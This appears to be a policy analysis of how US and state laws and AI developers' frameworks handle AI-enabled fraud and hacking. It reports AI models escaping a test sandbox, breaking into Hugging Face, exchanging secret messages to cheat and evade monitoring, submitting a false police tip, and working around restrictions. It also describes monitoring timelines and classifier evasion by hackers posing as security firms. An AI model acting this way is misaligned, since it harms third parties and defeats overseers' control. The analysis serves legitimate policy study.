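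Shruti Rajagopalan gives a more practical reply to the comparison with companies in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She argues that legal persons that aren't human, from Roman associations to modern corporations, have always acted through human officeholders, whom the authorities can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may act without any such person, so making it a legal person would still leave the authorities with nobody to question. According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality*, the Law Commission presented legal personality as a possible option for more advanced AI, but also recognised that a convicted AI would need some form of sanction.

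For now, prosecutors have only a weak argument for charging an AI agent under American hacking law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act defines a person to include a "legal or other entity", and a prosecutor might claim that an agent is one. But everything else in the definition is a human being or an organisation, and courts usually interpret general words in light of the specific ones before them. The prosecutor would also have to prove what the agent intended.

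### Longer sentences or existing law

Members of Congress have proposed making AI use an aggravating factor in fraud. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Congress' *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025) in November 2025. Dunn argued that the law must keep up with AI's rapid progress, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI fraud bill seeks to criminalize deepfakes of federal officials* (2025). The bill sets these maximum penalties for crimes committed with AI's assistance:

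| Crime | Maximum fine with AI | Maximum prison term with AI | Current maximum prison term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mail or wire fraud | $1 million | 20 years | 20 years, or 30 if it affects a bank or disaster relief |
| Bank fraud | $2 million | 30 years | 30 years |
| Most money laundering | $1 million or three times the sum involved | 20 years | 20 years |
| Impersonating a federal official | $1 million | 3 years | 3 years |

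The bill would therefore raise fines without raising the maximum prison terms. The higher fines might matter less than they appear to, because federal courts can already fine an offender up to twice what he gained or his victims lost. A fraudster who took $500,000 could face a $1 million fine today. The bill would also double the $1 million fine for mail and wire fraud that affects a bank or disaster relief, whether or not the criminal used AI. Impersonating a federal official is already a crime, so the bill's wording on AI impersonation mostly clarifies the law.

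"With the assistance of artificial intelligence" is also a very broad test. It would cover both a fraudster who runs a thousand agents and one who asked a chatbot to correct his spelling. Federal sentencing guidelines already recommend longer terms when a fraud takes more money or has more victims, so the fraudster with a thousand agents would usually face a longer sentence anyway. The best argument for a specific increase is that AI makes offenders harder to catch, because they need fewer accomplices, and a heavier penalty might make up for the lower risk of arrest. That would be a reason to increase penalties for criminals who delegate the work to AI, but the bill does not distinguish them from those who use it for minor help.

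The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 later took the same approach. It would have doubled fines for mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering when criminals used AI, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Its sponsors have since split it into separate bills. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven had cleared the House Science Committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor.

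President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 relied on existing laws. It told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI for computer fraud, unauthorised access and wire fraud, including those who use AI agents to take data illegally. It also ruled out compulsory licensing of AI models, according to the National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). Mondaq's *AI Authentication Management*, a legal commentary on the order, argues that the federal law on identity fraud also suits autonomous attacks, in which a user can choose a target and leave the AI to work. On this view, the problem with AI crime is catching the criminals, which new offences would not make easier.

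This is persuasive for delegated crime, where the fraudster and the hacker are already guilty. But Mondaq also reports that in the months after the order, frontier models from leading laboratories left their test environments, reached the open internet and got into other companies' systems without authorisation. The order targets anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access" a computer. If nobody at a laboratory told its model to break in, prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone there had intentionally accessed those systems.

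## Which cases would the definitions cover?

An event counts as the kind of disaster these laws describe only if a model does something on their list, such as carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, and the harm is large enough. Under California's SB 53, unsupervised crime must cause harm on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists that level of harm and unsupervised crime as separate forms of catastrophic risk, as if either were enough.

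Six cases show how much four versions of the definition differ. The versions are SB 1047 as California's legislature passed it in August 2024, the RAISE Act as New York's passed it in June 2025, SB 53 as it stood in July 2025, and the current clause, which California and New York share. Three of the cases happened: the JadePuffer attack, the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, and a false murder tip that an Anthropic model sent to a Philadelphia police website in July 2026. The other three are invented:

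- A man tells an agent to wipe the computers of as many manufacturers as it can, then leaves it to work. It releases one worm, which destroys $2 billion worth of machines and data.
- A home-repair company gives an agent its billing system and tells it to raise receipts. The agent knowingly bills three million customers $400 each for work that nobody did, and they pay.
- A gang breaks into a cryptocurrency exchange and steals $1.5 billion. Its members choose the target and direct every stage, but a model writes their phishing emails and some of their code.

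The table's four middle columns show only whether the event is of a listed kind, and the last shows whether it is large enough.

| Case | SB 1047 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 53, July 2025 | Current clause | Large enough? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JadePuffer | Probably | Depends on what oversight means | Yes | Depends on what oversight means | No |
| Espionage campaign | Possibly | No | Yes | No | No |
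| $2 billion worm | Yes | Depends on what oversight means | Yes | Depends on what oversight means | Yes |
| Three million false bills | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but disputable under the current clause |
| $1.5 billion theft by a gang | Probably not | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| False murder tip | No | Possibly | No | No | No |

These answers are readings of the text, and a court or regulator could disagree. Official interpretations may come first from New York, where the amended Act lets a new state office make rules, according to Pozza and colleagues. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries of reported incidents every year from January 2027 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Those summaries may at least show what developers thought they had to report.

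### Why the four versions disagree

SB 1047 required only that human oversight be limited, so it easily fits the worm and JadePuffer. The espionage campaign is harder to fit because the bill's crime clause required death, serious injury, or damage to or loss of property, and a company still has its data after someone copies it. The separate clause on critical infrastructure might have applied, since the hackers' targets included banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but Anthropic didn't name the ones they got into. The bill also had a catch-all for "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. A prosecutor might have tried to use it against the gang, but a theft from a cryptocurrency exchange is a poor example of a threat to public safety.

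The July 2025 version of SB 53 was the broadest on hacking, because it covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", however closely people directed it. The gang's theft therefore meets that version's requirements for type and size of harm, provided the model's emails and code materially contributed to it. If the gang had talked an employee into sending the money, the crime would have been fraud, and even the July version would not have covered it, because the members directed the model closely. The enacted version does not cover the theft in either form.

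JadePuffer raises a further problem because the current clause applies only to frontier models. Sysdig found evidence that the attacker used several models, according to CyberScoop, but hasn't publicly identified the ones that ran the attack. If those models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the clause doesn't apply, whoever was supervising them.

The worm clearly meets the size threshold only because the $2 billion loss was destroyed property. If $1.2 billion of it had been lost production, as most of the Jaguar Land Rover loss was, the current clause might count only the other $800 million, which is below its threshold but would have met SB 1047's.

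### What "no meaningful human oversight" means

The phrase "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" could mean only that nobody supervised the agent's steps, or it could mean that nobody set its criminal goal either. The first reading would include delegated crime, while the second would include only undirected crime. JadePuffer and the $2 billion worm would count only under the first reading, because in both a person chose the goal and the agent did the rest. The other four cases would be classified the same way under either reading.

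The wording favours looking only at whether a person was involved in carrying out the steps of the crime, even if someone ordered it. Oversight, intervention and supervision are things a person does while the work is going on, and legislators who wanted to exclude crimes that a person had ordered could have written "direction" or "instruction". The definition also has a separate clause for a model that evades the control of its developer or user. If the crime clause covered only crimes nobody had asked for, the two clauses would overlap heavily.

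California's stated reasons for passing the law also suggest that it covers crimes in which a person sets the AI's goal. The legislature wrote that advanced models could pose catastrophic risks through "both malicious uses and malfunctions", and gave AI-enabled hacking as an example. In a malicious use, the user normally sets the goal. This argument is weaker for New York, because the findings in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) closely follow California's but mention only "capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", leaving out malicious uses and hacking.

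A court that considered the drafting of SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would probably conclude that delegated crime counts, because the legislature dropped the word "autonomously" during that drafting. There is still a respectable case for the narrower meaning. JadePuffer's operator chose the victim and provided the servers, which is meaningful involvement in the ordinary sense. Some commentators' summaries of the clause also suggest a model acting for itself, though they are only summaries. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* shortens it to "autonomous crime", and Americans for Responsible Innovation calls it "autonomous criminal activity such as cyberattacks".

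The espionage campaign falls outside the definitions on either reading, because the hackers approved the move from scouting to breaking in. Their approvals took only a few minutes but can still count as meaningful, because the hackers had enough time to say no and good reason to check a model that kept inventing results.

### Are three million thefts a single incident?

The home-repair company's customers lost $1.2 billion in total. That would have been enough under SB 1047 and the June 2025 RAISE Act, neither of which required the losses to come from one incident. It would also have been enough under the July version of SB 53, because false bills from one agent are easy to call a "scheme, or course of conduct". The current clause requires "a single incident", and there are at least three ways to count one:

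| What counts as one incident? | Largest loss from one incident | Covered? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each false bill | $400 | No |
| Everything the agent does in one continuous run | $1.2 billion if it sends all the bills overnight, much less if it stops and starts for a year | Depends on the timing |
| Everything that follows from one cause, such as giving the agent the billing system | $1.2 billion | Yes |

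The clause refers to an incident in which a model is "engaging in conduct", and conduct can consist of many acts, which supports counting by run or by cause. California's decision to delete "scheme, or course of conduct" is evidence against this. It is less direct evidence in New York, which never had those words to delete, although its legislators replaced a definition that had no such limit. Both laws also require the official incident report form to include the incident's date. A worm or a break-in usually has a date, but a year of false billing has one only if the company gives the day it began.

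Bills that went out in one night would probably count as a single incident, because one fault caused them all and nobody had a chance to step in. Bills spread evenly over a year probably would not. The agent would send about 8,200 bills and take $3.3 million a day, so it would need ten months to reach $1 billion, and customers would complain long before then. If managers read the complaints and left the agent running, a developer could argue that people had been overseeing it, which would be a second reason the definition would not cover the slow version.

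If a fraudster had started the agent instead, anyone who thinks the clause excludes crimes with a human goal would leave the case out, however they counted the incidents. It is even harder to count a gang's use of hundreds of separate agents over months as a "single incident", although the victims could lose just as much.

### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything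 or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the tip went to spam and nobody forwarded it to the police. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, a delay the police department called "unacceptable".

The false tip probably meets the oversight requirement on either reading, because nobody had asked the model to lie or was watching when it submitted the tip. But it doesn't meet the crime requirement. A person who invented such a sighting would be lying to the police, which can be an offence, but it isn't murder, assault, extortion or theft, and filling in a public form isn't a cyberattack. Even if a model's false tips tied up a city's detectives for months, the current clause would probably not apply unless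 someone could show that the flood of messages amounted to an attack on the police computers.

The tip might have been the kind of crime that the June 2025 RAISE Act covered, since the act included any offence in New York's penal law that required intent, recklessness or gross negligence. SB 1047's list of crimes was just as long, but the bill also required injuries or property losses that the tip did not cause.

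Neither California's nor New York's current law required Anthropic to report the tip, because it injured nobody and caused no catastrophic harm. If it had been a critical safety incident, disclosing it nine days after discovery would have met California's 15-day deadline but missed New York's 72-hour one. The bill that the New York State Senate passed in 2025 included a rule on behaviour no user had requested, which might have applied. But Anthropic could have replied that it had requested the behaviour, because it had told the model to make up tasks and perform them.

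### Small incidents as evidence of a large risk

The current laws define a "foreseeable and material risk", so an incident far too small to be a catastrophe can still be evidence that one is possible. Its value as evidence depends on whether a larger version would be of a kind the laws list.

The Philadelphia tip shows that a model may deceive strangers without being asked to when its instructions leave a gap, and an agent with that habit could do real damage in a billing department. But the model gained nothing by lying, and a single invented sighting is very weak evidence about theft. Anthropic attributed most of the incidents in the same report to what it calls "persistence", in which a model that can't complete a task as given works around a restriction instead of stopping. Persistence is more relevant to the home-repair company, whose agent had to raise receipts and may have had no honest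 way to do it.

If the definitions cover crime that a person delegates to an AI, JadePuffer is good evidence of a listed risk, because the same agent could attack more companies. If they cover only crime that no person directed, a developer could disregard JadePuffer, because a person would also have started the larger attack. The meaning of "oversight" therefore affects what developers should assess now, before any disaster reaches a court.

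A better example than either came from OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models were in an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and worked out that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to the test. They then broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it to the test.

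OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test or attack another company. No person directed this cyberattack, so it is the kind of event the clause lists on either reading, and it falls outside the definition only because it was too small. It also fits the separate clause on evading a developer's control. It is strong evidence of a foreseeable risk, because a model with the same abilities could have broken into a hospital if it had expected to find the answers there.

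KQED reported that California's law didn't require OpenAI to report the attack, because the attack injured nobody and caused no catastrophic harm, and because the law excludes this kind of safety evaluation. KQED is right about the harm, but the exclusion is narrower than it suggested. It applies only to the duty to report models that deceive their developer, and only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior", whereas OpenAI was testing for hacking. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that an independent review found several hundred agents had exchanged over 70,000 secret messages about how to cheat on the test. If the agents used those messages to deceive OpenAI and get around its monitoring, and this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, the law arguably did require a report.

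Courts could rule on the claims in two lawsuits over the attack without considering what the definition means by "meaningful human oversight" or "single incident". A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in September under California's anti-hacking and unfair competition laws. It argued that developers can't escape responsibility by claiming that "an AI did it", according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. OpenAI called that suit completely without merit. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI, alleging a public nuisance and unfair competition, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported. He described the attack as one of 80 known incidents.

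### Crimes that people direct

The current clause leaves out most of what criminals have so far done with AI, and it fits accidents at AI companies much better than organised crime. In all five of the hacking operations that Anthropic and the security companies described, people set the targets, at least at first, and in most of them people also made important decisions during the operation. The documented attacks that nobody directed came from developers' own tests. Besides the Hugging Face case, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

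Human direction is also a poor guide to how much a model adds to an attack. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) judges how much AI helped hackers by the speed, scale and depth of their attacks. A hacker who makes five decisions in a campaign and leaves the rest to a model may gain nearly as much on all three as one who makes none. Yet the clause covers only the second hacker's attack, and only if delegated crime counts.

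SB 53 is meant to make developers look for dangerous abilities before a crime happens. Prosecutors don't need it to charge the gang that stole $1.5 billion, because theft and computer fraud are already crimes. But prosecution comes after the event, and California would not have learned from it that a model could help steal that much. Prosecution is also little use against hackers who work for a hostile government.

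Developers can also object that they shouldn't have to answer for every customer who misuses a general-purpose tool. Bores had a similar worry about users who manipulate a model into breaking obscure laws. The objection was serious against SB 1047, which could have stopped a company from releasing a model. It is weaker against the current laws, which contain no such ban. Adding directed crime to the definition would give developers more to assess without making them liable for the crimes.

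The best argument for the narrow clause is that a wide one would cover ordinary tools. Almost any capable model can "assist in a cyberattack" by correcting code or translating an email. The July text limited this by requiring that the model contribute materially to a catastrophe. But a developer would still have had to consider every way a routine service might help a hacker, and would probably have written the same vague paragraph about each new model.

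That is a good reason to reject "assist", but it doesn't justify excluding every attack that a person directs. The weapons clause in the same definition covers a model that gives "expert-level assistance" to someone making a weapon, however involved that person is. Legislators could have used the same test for cyberattacks. The test would cover the $1.5 billion theft if the model had found the flaw that let the gang in, but not if it had only corrected the spelling in their emails. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but doesn't consider the work finished.

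## How do AI developers assess and limit the risk?

SB 53 largely lets the biggest developers decide which abilities are dangerous and what to do about them. OpenAI's framework covers cyberattacks more broadly than the law does, because it includes attacks that a person directs, but it has no category for fraud. Anthropic's published rules for blocking criminals also focus on hacking.

### Where crime appears in the frameworks

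Most frameworks set capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. These thresholds are levels of ability that would pose a severe risk and require new protections.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and the European code. The framework covers risks of severe harm, including "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages or losses" from a single incident. California's definition is similar but also counts serious injuries.

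OpenAI gives cyberattacks their own category, with three tiers. A model reaches the second if it can help small groups expand their attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It can reach the third by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high-level desired goal", which describes delegated crime well. The category covers any model that makes attacks easier for "malicious actors", so OpenAI can assess an attack like JadePuffer without first deciding how much human oversight is meaningful.

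OpenAI's framework puts theft and extortion under loss of control, a category that includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. OpenAI took this wording almost verbatim from the law but left out "theft by false pretense". Fraud might still count, since California treats it as a form of theft. The bigger problem is that an agent sending false invoices on a fraudster's instructions is still under human control. The category's tiers measure autonomy, deception and the ability to evade monitoring, and none of them mentions theft or fraud. OpenAI also has a category for harmful manipulation, but its examples are influence operations and election interference, so fraud that a person delegates to an agent has no obvious place in the framework.

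OpenAI also has an older, voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, which covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. The April 2025 version defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The $1.5 billion Bybit theft exceeded the legal threshold but was less than a hundredth of the framework's.

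Anthropic likewise has separate documents for the law and for its own policy. Its summary of its SB 53 framework lists cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, AI sabotage, and loss of control. The summary doesn't mention theft or fraud, but it is only a few sentences long, so the full framework may cover them under one of these headings. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in February and had no threshold for cyberattacks or fraud. Two of its four thresholds concerned chemical and biological weapons, and the other two concerned sabotage by AI systems and automated research. Anthropic explained that it used "catastrophic" in this policy for the very worst outcomes, such as threats to human existence, and dealt with the statutory definition elsewhere.

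| Document | Autonomous cyberattack | Theft and extortion | Fraud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's framework for SB 53 | Own category, three tiers | Under loss of control | Not named |
| OpenAI's voluntary policy, April 2025 | Own category | No category | No category |
| Anthropic's summary of its SB 53 framework | Own category | Not named | Not named |
| Anthropic's voluntary policy, February 2026 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

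In a policy proposal published in June, Anthropic (2026) asks governments to concentrate on biological weapons, cyber operations, loss of control and automated AI research, because the potential harm is severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. These criteria may explain why fraud gets so little attention. Fraud is plausible in the near term, but it mostly consists of separate losses, some of which a bank can refund.

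Other companies chose different risks to cover. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI covered cyberattacks in their 2025 policies, and Google DeepMind also covered harmful manipulation. Meta went further in its 2025 framework, listing large-scale fraud and scams among the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent.

A threshold is useful only if the company does something when a model reaches it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, recently found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines, KQED reported. Anthropic said it changed its policy because, if one company pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. That argument is reasonable, but if every developer acts on it, none will pause.

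### What the companies test

OpenAI first runs automated tests that approximate the dangerous ability. If a model does well enough, the company brings in human experts and outside evaluators. It treats a test result as a minimum estimate of the model's ability, since users may later find ways to get better results from it. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that it had.

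By 7 August 2026, OpenAI thought GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its voluntary policy. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model could find new flaws and work out how to use them against many well-defended targets, without a person directing each step. Two days later it released the model with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). A model can therefore be released after reaching the top level, but the public's safety then depends much more on the protections, because the company can no longer argue that the model isn't capable enough to do serious harm.

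Fraud has no comparable rating. In its SB 53 framework, OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it is in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It thinks many manipulation risks are better handled by monitoring after release than by testing beforehand. This view has some merit, because an offer of free furniture is a scam only if the furniture never arrives, and no test of the model's messages can reveal that.

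But developers can test for fraud. Squire's marketplace test was cheap to run, and Anthropic has tested its own model in simulated romance scams. A developer could use similar tests to set a threshold, for example by measuring how long an agent can run a simulated fraud before it needs a person's help. Such a threshold would be imprecise, but so are the ones companies already use. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that OpenAI's were mostly qualitative, with no clear link to particular tests or numbers.

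### Keeping criminals out

Developers combine several protections because each one fails in some cases. They train models to refuse harmful requests, and they run classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for dangerous use and block it. They also restrict who can use certain abilities, and they search past activity for signs of crime.

In a post about Claude Fable 5, which it has since followed with newer versions, Anthropic explained what the model's cyber classifiers were supposed to block:

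| Type of request | Examples | Intended response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Ransomware, worms, removing stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into systems, writing code to exploit flaws | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
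| Benign | Fixing known flaws, investigating an attack | Allow, apart from false alarms |

The high-risk row is the hardest to get right because a security tester and a criminal may send identical requests. The tester has permission from the system's owner, but the model usually can't check that. The hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign exploited this by claiming to work for security firms. Blocking all such requests avoids the problem but also stops honest testers. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* reports that OpenAI made a similar tradeoff with Astra, warning that the extra protections might "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work".

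Companies can reduce that problem by verifying security professionals and giving them fuller access. But this makes verified accounts worth stealing. Some hackers already run agents on their victims' AI accounts, and a hacker who took over a security firm's account might also get its fuller access.

Anthropic listed fraud, scams, cryptocurrency theft and general financial crime as outside the scope of these classifiers. It said separate classifiers block some of the excluded activities, but didn't specify which. Fraud is also harder for a classifier to recognise than ransomware code, because the early weeks of a romance scam look like friendship. None of the three commercial filters that Gressel and colleagues tested identified any of their romance scams.

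Users also look for jailbreaks, ways of wording a request that get around the protections. Anthropic has proposed scoring their severity from 0 to 4, based on how much a jailbreak adds to the attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to find and to turn into an attack. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors. This makes sense when a model finds a flaw that every scanner already detects, but it could underrate the labour saved. JadePuffer relied on old weaknesses that any competent hacker could have exploited, but the agent removed the need for a person to do the work.

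Monitoring whole accounts can catch misuse that checks on single requests miss. Each task in the espionage campaign looked harmless, but Anthropic recognised the operation from the overall pattern. The company can then ban the accounts and publish a threat report, which helps other developers look for the same group. But by then the criminals may have been at work for weeks, and they can open new accounts or move to another company's model.

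The best evidence that these measures help somewhat is that criminals complained about them on the forums Hughes and colleagues studied. But the complaints came mostly from low-skilled users, and the same measures have repeatedly failed to stop more determined ones.

### Containing the company's own models

Refusing requests and banning users does nothing to stop undirected crime, which an AI commits without a human criminal directing it. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused a major type of training on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restarted the large run on 28 August.

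OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also uses detectors that inspect a model's internal activity for every token it produces. The detectors pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, theft or destruction. OpenAI estimated in August that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the models it monitors.

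The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm before they must pause the activity. Taking an hour for both steps is fast for a human team, but the models work much faster. JadePuffer recovered from a failed login in half a minute. Because an alert may come after the damage is done, keeping the models off the internet matters more than the alerts.

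Once a customer is using the model, the developer can't block its access to the outside world, because the customer needs it to send emails and bills. OpenAI says it monitors most external uses too. A monitor could detect an agent breaking into a server, but would have much more trouble detecting the home-repair company's three million false bills, which look genuine to anyone without the records of who did what work.

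### What the companies have reported

No developer is publicly known to have reported a critical safety incident under California's SB 53. This isn't good evidence that none has happened, because the public can't obtain developers' reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025) and the state hasn't yet published its first anonymised summary. New York's reporting duty hasn't begun.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

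The public learned about the attack because OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed it and OpenAI then let outside researchers investigate. The researchers found that about 700 agents had taken part. When an investigation is voluntary, the company can also limit what it covers. OpenAI restricted the researchers to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

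Watchdogs can also test the law by complaining that a developer broke its own framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released a new coding model, which OpenAI disputed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Such a complaint depends on what the company promised, so a watchdog has no basis for one about fraud if the framework contains no promise about it.

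OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047 in 2024, has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

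In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of, among other things, how companies might report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The recommendations, published on 18 November, would widen incident reporting, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and let the state order an emergency shutdown (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). None of this is law yet. Loss-of-control reports would cover another Hugging Face attack, but not fraud committed by agents that are following the fraudster's instructions.

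### Models beyond the developer's control

A shutdown order works only if someone can carry it out. *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report on Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals to California, notes that a developer can't always switch off copies of an open-weight model running on other people's computers. Nor can the developer ban anyone from running them.

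The profit formula shows roughly how much this matters. In the false invoice scheme, a fraudster who can cash out 100 payments makes $30,000 before fixed costs if her agent costs $0.50 per company. Safeguards that quadrupled that cost to $2 would eliminate her profit. But if an open-weight model could do the same work for $1, she would switch to it and still make $20,000. Safeguards on commercial models can raise her costs only to what she would pay to use the next best model without them.

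Hackers who are blocked from the newest models may have to use much less capable ones. AISI put the best open-weight model four to seven months behind the leaders, so safeguards on the newest models give defenders about that long to fix the flaws those models can find. This delay helps much less against fraud, because small models that researchers ran on their own hardware could already write personalised phishing emails in the German university trial.

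### What banks and phone companies can do

A bank can stop a payment no matter which model wrote the invoice. If banks closed the fraudster's accounts twice as fast, so that she could cash out only 50 payments, her profit would fall from $30,000 to $15,000 with the commercial model, or from $20,000 to $10,000 with the open one. Similarly, the campaign against counterfeit software sellers worked by cutting off the few banks that took their card payments.

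Banks can hold a first payment to a new account for a day, check that the account's name matches the supplier's, and share information about accounts that receive stolen money, known as mule accounts. Delays annoy honest customers, so banks need a reason to take these steps. In October 2024, Britain began requiring banks to reimburse most people tricked into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000, and to split the cost between the sending and receiving banks. The receiving bank, which has the thief as a customer, therefore loses money if it doesn't look for mule accounts. These rules don't help a victim who sends cryptocurrency abroad.

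Telephone companies can check whether a caller is entitled to use the number that appears on the recipient's screen, and they can limit the number of calls or messages from a new customer. Fraudsters get around the limits with phone farms, but they have to replace each phone the company cuts off.

These measures do little against a destructive worm, because its author doesn't need to collect any money. Software companies and network owners have to limit the damage by fixing flaws and keeping backups that an intruder can't reach.
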